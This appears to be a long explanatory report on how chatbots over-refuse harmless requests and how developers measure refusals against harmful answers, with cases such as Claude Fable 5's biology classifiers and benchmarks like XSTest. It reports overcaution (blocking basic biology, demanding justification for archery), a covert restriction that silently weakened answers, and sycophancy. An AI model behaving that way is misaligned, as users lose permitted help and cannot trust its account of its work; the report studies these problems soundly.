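In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how nine models responded to two sets of requests. One set had 45 requests that sounded harmless but could serve a bad purpose. For example, a camper might ask how to make fire without matches, and so might someone who wants to destroy evidence. The other set had 440 requests that sounded harmful but were harmless in the right context. The researchers sent each request alone, then with a benign motive, and then with a malicious one.

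The models refused more often when the request sounded harmful. Their responses also depended on the stated motive. When a request sounded innocent, they often answered in full if the motive was benign and refused in various ways if it was malicious. So a user whose request sounds harmful can sometimes avoid a refusal by explaining its purpose.

Some of this sensitivity to wording is justified, because requests that sound harmful probably are harmful more often than those that don't. To show that a model is reacting to a word rather than to a real risk, researchers need obviously harmless requests that contain the word. Several tests for false refusals use such requests. Pasch's examples of refused jokes and video-game questions are suggestive, but nobody traced those refusals to the models' training.

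### The change from GPT‑5.2 to GPT‑5.3 Instant

GPT‑5.2 Instant balked at the long-distance archery question on the grounds that detailed trajectory work could make a weapon more effective. It offered to continue if the purpose was a story, a game or a physics lesson, and asked whether the user was interested in one of these or in real archery. In effect, an archer had to justify practising an ordinary sport, and the honest answer, real archery, was the one the model had treated as a problem.

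In March 2026, after users complained, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3 Instant, which it said made far fewer unnecessary refusals. It gave percentages for the reduction in factual errors but not for the reduction in refusals.

In its announcement, OpenAI did not say whether the caution came from training data, a reward, a filter or an instruction. The reason GPT‑5.2 Instant gave does not settle the matter, because a model can produce a plausible justification for a refusal without access to what happened in its training. The case is therefore not specific evidence for unequal consequences, AI judges or alarming words as the cause. It does show user feedback reducing refusals, as we would expect from the votes on Arena. OpenAI noted that problems of tone and conversational flow do not always show up in benchmarks.

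### Deliberate caution in Claude Fable 5

The origin of Claude Fable 5's caution is much clearer, because Anthropic chose it and explained why. The company released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. These requests concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another.

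Safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller models, decided which requests to pass on. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Because that is an average across users, a biology teacher could have triggered them repeatedly while someone who only wrote marketing copy might never have noticed them.

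When The Verge tested Anthropic's Fable 5, the model would not answer questions about cell membranes, mitochondria, the causes of hay fever or how asthma drugs work, according to ifeng's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026). It sometimes answered "What is cancer?" and "What is DNA?". Opus 4.8 generally gave a full answer when Fable 5 would not. The technology site Silicon Canals reports that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, triggered the biology classifier in Anthropic's coding tool with sessions that contained only the word "Hello".

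Another model answered these questions, so the user still got a response. These cases also don't fit neatly into the usual definition of a false refusal, which depends on the developer's own rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so blocking the question about mitochondria followed the rules in force at the time. Anthropic nevertheless called such cases false positives, which is reasonable, since otherwise a developer could report no false refusals just by writing broader rules.

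Anthropic's main reason was that Fable 5 could outperform experts at some complex biological tasks, and might give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Legitimate biology is also hard to separate from dangerous biology, so a malicious user can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes human blood pressure crash.

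The company therefore added what it calls a safety margin, which means the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch. An invented example shows why such a margin affects so many people. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. If the developer widens the margin to catch the last harmful request, and the classifier then flags 10% of harmless requests, it blocks about 90,000 more of them. That is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does more than about 90,000 times as much harm as one false alarm. That ratio would be absurd for an ordinary crime, but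 it might be realistic for a weapon that could cause a pandemic.

Passing requests to Opus 4.8 also made each false alarm less harmful than a flat refusal would have been. If a false alarm did a tenth as much harm, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from about 1% to 0.1%. A company that can offer a decent substitute therefore has reason to block more requests, even though each blocked user is better off than if they had been refused.

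The events of June support the view that a company loses far more when its safeguards fail than when they block harmless requests. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The company lost nearly three weeks of business with its newest model, although it said several less capable models could do everything in the Amazon report. Complaints about refused questions on mitochondria had no comparable effect. When Fable 5 came back, it had a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

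### What the critics objected to

The angriest criticism of Fable 5 was about a hidden restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the model's 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Users were not notified when this happened, unlike with the biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

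Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Within a day of the launch, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right."

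The critics were right about the secrecy. Users who don't know that a chatbot has weakened its answer may rely on it instead of asking someone else, as they could after an open refusal. Secrecy also makes the company's feedback misleading, because a thumbs-down on such an answer looks like a complaint about the model's ability rather than about a restriction.

Some objections to the restriction applied just as much once it was visible. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for advanced AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress, including research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

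Some people who thought the safeguards were excessive did not oppose the release. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic defends the broad biology classifier by saying that a narrower one would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. This is a fairly strong argument, because a delay would have kept everyone on older models for everything, whereas the broad classifier kept biology users on them mainly for biology. The argument is weaker for someone like the disease modeller, who could not get Fable 5 to respond even to a greeting. And a user who pays for a new model without knowing how much of their work it will pass to the old one has reason to feel misled.

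On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had retrained the biology classifier. It had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the rules that the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, and produced new training examples from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 passed biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often. It could now help with laboratory results, symptoms, school biology and more clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet suitable for professional biology research or drug development.

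If the mix of requests stayed the same, the new classifier allowed about 85 of every 100 requests that the old one had blocked. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no detection rates. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and how much came from accepting a little more risk.

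Fable 5 shows that users can receive far more refusals than they want even when the company reads their feedback correctly. Anthropic expected the frustration and accepted it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also complicated outside testing, because evaluators had to separate out the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered.

### Partial help

Chatbots can respond in ways that fall between a full answer and a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues tested several of these with 480 people in the United States. Each person sent two requests to each of four chatbots, imagining a harmless motive for one request and a malicious motive for the other. GPT-4o had written the answers in advance in five styles. An explained refusal gives a reason, and a redirection declines but offers related information. Partial help discusses the subject in general terms and leaves out practical details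 without saying so.

Participants rated each answer on several scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, estimated with the researchers' statistical model.

| Answer | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial help | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
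| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

People were 1.4 points less satisfied with partial help than with a full answer, and 3.5 points less satisfied with a flat refusal. The motive they imagined having explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction. They preferred full answers even when playing someone with malicious intentions, so satisfaction is a poor guide to which requests a chatbot should refuse.

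Partial help is a doubtful solution to false refusals. The study's partial answers were deliberately vague, and participants rated them at once without having to use them. Someone who needed to light a fire without matches would have discovered the vagueness only when they tried to follow the answer. The answers also concealed that they were incomplete, which is what critics disliked about Fable 5's hidden restriction. Redirection also offered related information but included an open refusal, and it scored 1.3 points lower than partial help for satisfaction. The two styles also differed in content, so the study cannot show how much of partial help's advantage came from hiding the refusal. An answer that gives as much help as it safely can and says clearly what it omits might keep most of the advantage, but Zheng and colleagues did not test one.

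The nine models in the study seldom gave partial help on their own, possibly because of how reward models score it. The researchers had five open reward models and GPT-4o score the five response styles. Partial help often came last among the ways of declining, although people liked it best. When the request came with a malicious motive, several of the six scored a flat refusal highest. But the scores varied, and for harmful-sounding requests, two reward models preferred full answers whatever the motive. For innocent-sounding requests with a benign motive, the researchers say reward models favoured full and partial answers over refusals.

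A vague answer sometimes deserves a low score, particularly when the request is harmless and a full answer would be better. A low score is harder to justify when the alternative is a flat refusal. In the earlier example of 100 requests with a 2% chance of harm, answering them all produces a loss of 200, and refusing them all produces a loss of 98. Judging by the satisfaction ratings, partial help is about 0.4 times as bad for a harmless user as a flat refusal. If it also does a twentieth of the harm of a full answer, giving partial help to all 100 users produces a loss of about 39 from the harmless requests and 10 from the harmful ones, or 49 in total. Partial help remains better than refusing as long as it does less than about 29% of the harm of a full answer.

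## How do developers measure helpfulness against refusals?

Before a developer replaces refusals with partial help or loosens a classifier, it needs to know how often its chatbot refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones. To calculate either rate, someone must first decide which requests the chatbot should answer.

### Written standards

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that set out how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that needless caution has real drawbacks and is not a safe default. Its examples include refusing a reasonable request because of a very unlikely harm, adding too many warnings, lecturing users who did not ask for ethical advice, and assuming bad intentions without good reason. Anthropic also objects to Claude doing a weaker version of a task without telling the user.

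For unclear requests, the constitution suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix are curious or want to stay safe, and the few who mean harm could easily find the answer elsewhere, so Claude should answer. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

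Under OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, a model should assume that users mean well. It should refuse only when one of OpenAI's rules, or an instruction that outranks the user's, requires it to.

The correct response can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes stricter rules for users who appear to be under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. A refusal that is correct for a 15-year-old may therefore be wrong for an adult. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

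Outside researchers usually write their own standard so they can compare companies whose rules differ. A refusal they count as false may follow the developer's rules exactly, as nearly all of Fable 5's biology blocks did at launch. Their results can help a biologist choose between two chatbots, but do not show whether either developer's safeguards work as intended.

### Two error rates

The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a chatbot refuses. The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers. Neither rate means much alone, because a chatbot that answers everything has a false-refusal rate of zero, and one that refuses everything has a harmful-answer rate of zero.

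When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones. If Anthropic had tested only malicious requests, the new model would have looked like a clear improvement, even though it might have been less useful to a programmer trying to fix a security hole.

The harmful and harmless requests should also resemble each other. If the harmful ones are about bombs and the harmless ones are about cake, a model can easily score well just by recognising the subject. Telling a harmful request from a harmless one is much harder when both are about the same chemical.

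The harmful-answer rate can make a chatbot look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. If a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests and someone tries 20 wordings of the same request, at least one will succeed 64% of the time, assuming each has an independent 5% chance. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore passes the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. People with harmless questions are less likely to try 20 times, so the false-refusal rate is probably closer to what they experience.

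### Youden's J and rare harmful requests

Researchers sometimes combine the two rates into one number, Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for judging medical tests:

J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A chatbot that refuses every request it should and answers all the others has a J of 1. A chatbot that refuses everything has a J of 0, as does one that refuses nothing, so a developer can't raise J just by making a chatbot more cautious about everything.

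However, two chatbots with nearly the same J can treat their users very differently. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and 1%. Their J values are 0.85 and 0.84. The table shows what each model would do with a million requests if one in 1,000 were harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 1,000 | 950 | 850 |
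| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 150 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 999,000 | 99,900 | 9,990 |

Model A refuses 100 more harmful requests, but it also refuses about 90,000 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if answering a harmful request does more than about 900 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one.

J hides this because it gives the two rates equal weight, even though harmless requests are far more common. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, h the share of those that the chatbot refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then the expected cost per request is:

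π · H · (1 − h) + (1 − π) · c · f

As before, H is the loss from a harmful answer and c the loss from a false refusal. If π·H equals (1 − π)·c, the formula simplifies to π·H·(1 − J), and the model with the higher J always has the lower total loss. With one harmful request in 1,000, the two are equal only when H is 999 times c. The next table gives the total loss from each model's errors at other ratios of H to c, using the loss from one false refusal as the unit.

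| Cost of a harmful answer, in false refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104,900 | 24,990 |
| 1,000 | 149,900 | 159,990 |
| 10,000 | 599,900 | 1,509,990 |

Which model is better therefore depends on the subject, so developers should report both rates for each subject and say roughly how common harmful requests are.

### Test sets for false refusals

Röttger and colleagues wrote one of the first widely used tests, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts use an alarming word in an innocent sense, as in a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The unsafe prompts are worded similarly but ask for something harmful, so a model cannot do well on both sets just by reacting to words like "kill".

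Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its default system prompt, which included an instruction to be safe, and 14% without that system prompt. Many of these refusals therefore came from a system prompt that a developer could easily remove.

XSTest's small size matters more as models improve. If a model refuses none of the 250 safe prompts, its true false-refusal rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The test can show that a model is badly over-cautious, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.7%.

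OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger. They had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them to sound harmful but be harmless. AI judges voted on which ones were really harmless. The dataset has about 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, plus 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. So models at the time differed mostly in how readily they refused rather than in how well they recognised harm.

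When AI judges decide which questions are harmless, a test can miss some of the most widespread false refusals among chatbots. If most models wrongly treat a certain kind of question as dangerous, the judges will probably vote to remove it from the test.

RefusalBench, a biology test from May 2026, isolates the effect of risk more carefully. (Another benchmark with the same name tests whether models decline to answer from flawed source documents.) The biology test has 141 prompts of the kind a legitimate researcher might send, arranged in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stays the same but the biological risk rises from harmless to borderline to dual-use, meaning the answer could serve good or bad ends. The test also includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse, but three models did not refuse them.

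The 19 models in the test refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with Anthropic's models than with other companies'. This estimate is very uncertain because the test included few models. An analysis that allows for similarities between answers from the same model gives a range of about 6 to 78 times. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same code, which indicated a safety policy. This is more consistent with a small set of standard refusals than with a model reasoning about each request, so a user who reached the same model by another route might have received fewer refusals.

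Grok 4.20 had the highest J in this test, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching dual-use requests. A developer who looked only at the overall refusal rate could not have known which of these models distinguished between risk levels. But J rewards a model for refusing dual-use requests, and many people have good reasons for sending them, so a vaccine researcher might prefer a model with a low J that answers everything.

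Health-ORSC-Bench, from early 2026, tested 30 models on 31,920 harmless but borderline health prompts in seven categories, including self-harm and medical misinformation. Some of the more cautious models refused up to 80% of the hardest prompts. The test also measures whether a model gives safe and useful guidance, which most earlier benchmarks did not.

### Prompts that real users never send

A chatbot that refuses 80% of the questions on a hard test may still answer most health questions. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless questions about drugs and 1% of other harmless questions. Its false-refusal rate would be 10.5% on a test where half the harmless questions are about drugs, but about 1.2% in ordinary use if only 1% of the harmless questions people ask are about drugs.

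Synthetic prompts can also be unrealistic. When a model rewrites a harmful request into a harmless one, it often keeps the original structure and produces a question few people would ask. A chatbot trained to answer thousands of these questions may still refuse to help a nurse with a cover letter that mentions morphine, because her request looks nothing like them.

Real conversations avoid this problem, but developers often choose difficult ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results on its Production Benchmarks, which contain conversations representative of difficult real ones. OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

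OpenAI introduced these harder tests because its earlier ones had become relatively saturated: recent models scored so well on them that the remaining differences were not very informative. A saturated test may still be worth keeping because it can reveal a sudden deterioration, but developers need to keep looking for new failures if they want to measure progress.

Choosing prompts that a particular model failed also makes later models look better by comparison. OpenAI acknowledges this in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Two earlier models refused fewer of these prompts than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says this is expected because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. Similarly, the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset were selected based on certain models' refusals, so those models are bound to have high refusal rates on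 it. A new model may do better partly because it makes different mistakes.

A developer can estimate the false-refusal rate in ordinary use by sampling conversations at random and having reviewers read the refusals. If the chatbot refused 60 of 20,000 requests and reviewers judged 45 of those refusals false, then about 0.23% of all requests were falsely refused. This method is slow and raises privacy concerns, and the sample would contain few examples of rare subjects, so developers also need deliberately difficult test sets. However, random sampling is the only one of these methods that shows how many users have the problem.

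### Partial answers, lectures and hidden restrictions

All the rates so far treat a response as either a refusal or an answer, but many responses are neither. Half of the 18 leading models for which RefusalBench reports this gave hedged but useful answers to dual-use prompts. A count of refusals can't detect these answers, or lectures followed by thin answers. In its safety report on Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers "wet blanket" responses separately from sycophancy, so it evidently sees a problem there that refusal rates don't cover.

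Hidden restrictions are the hardest to detect. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's examples of what Fable 5's hidden restriction covered, such as building the systems used to train large models or designing specialised chips. A test that only counts refusals would have recorded the answers this restriction weakened as ordinary ones. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution, which says that Claude should be open about not helping, even if it doesn't say why.

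Testers are more likely to find such restrictions with tasks that a program can check. Suppose a model solves 80% of ordinary programming problems but only 50% of equally difficult problems about training AI. The gap would be suspicious, although the second subject might be harder for the model than people expected. The developer could find out by running the same problems with any restriction switched off, but outsiders usually can't do that.

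OpenAI changed its safety training in 2025 to account for partial answers. OpenAI explains in its safety report on GPT-5 that developers had traditionally trained models either to be as helpful as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether the rules allowed the request. This worked for openly malicious requests but worked badly for dual-use ones, which a model can often answer safely in general terms.

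OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained with OpenAI's newer method tries to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, rather than guessing the user's purpose. Training penalises unsafe content, with larger penalties for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. An answer that declines the request can still earn some of this reward by suggesting a safe alternative.

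Suppose a grader scores an answer's safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores. The table illustrates the benefit of separate scoring, using invented scores for four answers to the firework question.

| Answer | Counted as | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a wiring plan | Answered | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Explains how ignition works, says it is leaving out figures, and refers the user to the supplier's manual | Answered | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
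| Lecture on the dangers of fireworks, with one general tip | Answered | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Flat refusal | Refused | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Counting refusals gives the first three answers the same score. Graded scoring rates the second clearly higher, since a licensed organiser could use it but it would give a bomb-maker little help.

How the grader combines the scores also matters. If it averaged them, the exact figures would score 0.6 and the flat refusal 0.5, so an answer's helpfulness could outweigh its danger. Multiplying prevents this in the most serious cases, because a safety score of zero makes the product zero. But then the most dangerous answer ties with a flat refusal, even though the refusal is better. A developer can fix this by giving refusals a little credit for honesty or for pointing to other help.

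Graded scores depend more on judgement than counts do. A grader has to decide how much detail makes an explanation dangerous, and how useful an answer is to someone whose purpose it doesn't know. It may also overrate an answer that sounds helpful but leaves out the crucial step, as participants in Zheng and colleagues' study may have done when they rated vague partial answers. A developer should keep the separate safety and helpfulness scores, because their product alone doesn't show whether a low score came from danger or uselessness.

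### Errors in grading

To count refusals, developers need a person or a program to recognise them. The cheapest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Cui and colleagues used keywords for the full set of 80,000 OR-Bench prompts because having a strong model read every answer would have been expensive. They used GPT-4 for the smaller sets.

Keyword matching makes mistakes in both directions. It flags "I'm sorry to hear that your father is ill" and "I can't recommend this recipe highly enough" as refusals, and misses replies that politely change the subject. It also counts a chatbot as over-cautious when it says it can't open an attachment. If an update changes a model's usual refusal from "I can't help with that" to "Let's look at this another way", the measured refusal rate could fall sharply while the model refuses as often as before.

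AI judges understand context better, but small errors matter when refusals are rare. If a chatbot refuses a share r of harmless requests, and a judge detects a share d of these refusals but also wrongly flags a share e of ordinary answers, then:

measured rate = d · r + e · (1 − r)

Suppose a judge correctly flags 95% of refusals (d) and wrongly flags 1% of other answers (e), which would be good by most standards. A model that refuses 0.5% of harmless requests would then have a measured refusal rate of 1.47%, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers would not be refusals. A model that refuses 0.1% would have a measured rate of 1.09%. The first model refuses five times as often as the second, but its measured rate is only about a third higher.

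A developer can correct most of this by having people read every answer that the judge flags. For 10,000 answers from the first model, they would read about 147, which might take an afternoon. The count would still leave out refusals that the judge missed, but at a detection rate of 95% this makes little difference.

Recognising a refusal is easier than judging whether it was justified. AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do, so a developer who relies on an AI judge may underestimate unjustified refusals. Experts may also disagree with general reviewers. For example, a question about growing a virus in eggs might alarm a general reviewer, but a vaccine researcher would recognise the technique as standard.

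### Figures in system cards

Developers publish some of their results in system cards like the one for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic (2026) published one in April for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that it initially restricted to selected organisations. *Section 8*, a summary of the card, gives both error rates for two models on the same set of tests:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
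|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.41% of the harmless requests. This false-refusal rate can be compared with the other models' rates because the same company gave all the models the same kinds of prompt.

If we count every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal, Opus 4.6 has a higher J than Mythos Preview (0.986 versus 0.978). But suppose the test rates held in ordinary use and one request in 1,000 was harmful. Out of a million requests, Mythos Preview would refuse about 6,500 fewer harmless ones than Opus 4.6 and give about 14 more unsafe answers. Opus 4.6 would therefore be the better choice only if an unsafe answer did more than about 450 times as much damage as a false refusal.

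Almost all of the difference in safety came from requests about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of these, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. Some of these answers might be worth preventing even if each one prevented meant 450 false refusals, but many would not be, and the overall figures don't distinguish between them. Anthropic had just added this category to its tests and changed how it grouped some of the others, so the overall scores can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

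A low over-refusal rate in a system card may not reflect how often the product refuses requests. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. These results can both be true because Anthropic's statement covered other subjects, and separate classifiers caused the blocks Vals AI saw.

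Outside testers also disagreed about how to count Fable 5's blocked requests. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, included answers from the substitute model, Opus 4.8, in Fable 5's score. About 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, went to the substitute. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. If 8% of an index's tasks went to Opus 4.8 and it solved half of them, counting refusals as failures would lower the score by four percentage points.

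Other published figures for Fable 5 use different units. Anthropic's launch figure, fewer than 5%, counts sessions, which can each contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, and every request had the same independent chance of triggering a safeguard, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean only about 0.26% of requests. The figure also includes requests that Anthropic was right to block. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also reports an 85% cut in biology blocks in August, but this covers only one subject and can't be subtracted from the 5% to find a new overall rate.

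Anthropic says in its card for Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and that the safeguards would still block some harmless uses. It also reports that the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Without the safeguards, the model rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's standard tests.

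According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest versions still share one model and differ in their safeguards. A false-refusal rate for the model alone would therefore understate how often Fable wrongly refuses a biologist's questions. To measure that, testers would have to send the questions to Fable with its safeguards switched on.

OpenAI also tests GPT-6 Astra without the additional safeguards used in the product. The main score on its Production Benchmarks, the "safe completion rate", measures only whether the model's response and actions are allowed, so a flat refusal would pass. OpenAI assesses helpfulness separately, in a chart that plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra did better on this chart than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reports that it was less likely to refuse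 harmless requests or add needless or judgemental caveats.

This is better evidence than a fall in refusals alone, but it only compares models from one company. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change. The older models in a table may also be later versions than the ones OpenAI originally released.

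Before releasing GPT-6.2 in November 2026, OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and then adjusted the boundary for refusing high-risk requests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a large adjustment to a model's refusals. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested the model on requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. An early variant with its external classifiers switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. Variants with the full set of safeguards had already been refusing these requests, so anyone who tested only the finished product would have missed the change.

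The adjustment was sensible because the model needed to be able to refuse harmful requests that the classifiers missed. But refusing every harmful request on one test doesn't show whether the new variant detects attempts to evade screening or is simply more likely to refuse any question about biology. To find out, OpenAI would need to give both variants a matched set of harmless questions.

Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, reported unjustified refusals as a change from an earlier model rather than as a rate. A fall of two percentage points could leave the rate at 1% or at 38%, and a user would notice the difference. Each company also writes its own prompts and rules, so the cards can't be used to rank GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 by how often they refuse harmless requests. That would take an outside test that gives all three finished products the same harmless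 and harmful requests and grades the answers the same way.

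## How can a developer catch a worse model before full release?

Even a developer with good test sets has to decide whether a candidate model is worse than the one it would replace. An update can improve most answers and still make some worse, which engineers call a regression. Suppose a candidate has become evasive about tenancy law. When tenants ask how to get a deposit back, it tells them to see a lawyer, whereas the current model explains the rules. These questions make up 1% of conversations. The current model satisfies 80% of the people who ask them, the same share as for everyone else, but the candidate would satisfy only 40%.

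The developer can run the candidate model on stored prompts, have experienced staff talk to it, replay recent conversations through it, offer it to volunteers, and finally give it to a random sample of users. The early checks take few resources and put no users at risk, but they resemble ordinary use less.

### Stored prompts

An offline evaluation would reveal the tenancy problem only if the stored prompts included tenancy questions and the grader marked down evasive answers. Such tests are good at catching known faults because the developer can run the same prompts on every candidate model. In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so its good offline results were no evidence that the GPT-4o update was free of sycophancy.

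By August OpenAI had added a sycophancy test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so this offline result is not fully independent. But in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The improvement therefore extended to real conversations, although a grader that misses some kinds of flattery offline would miss them there too.

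Scores can also rise when a model hasn't improved. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, gives credit for each useful point, so longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports raw scores of 63.1 for GPT‑5 and 64.2 for its successor, GPT‑5.1, whose answers were about 45% longer. OpenAI then deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which turns the apparent slight improvement into a clear drop, from 57.7 for GPT‑5 to 50.9 for GPT‑5.1.

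A drop in a test score can also be misleading. GPT‑5.5 scored only 0.868 on a test for hateful content, but OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Graders also go out of date. Nie and colleagues tested a Meta reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024. It matched 72.5% of the choices in the September batch, but only 56–58% in the batches from October to December. Guessing would have matched half.

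### Experienced testers

A tester who asked about a deposit would notice the evasive answer at once, even if nobody had written a test for it. But testers hold few conversations and choose their own subjects. If 20 testers each had 50 conversations, with the same mix of subjects as users' conversations, about ten of the 1,000 would concern tenancy. If they mostly tried jokes and code, there might be none. Testers also can't estimate how many users a fault will affect.

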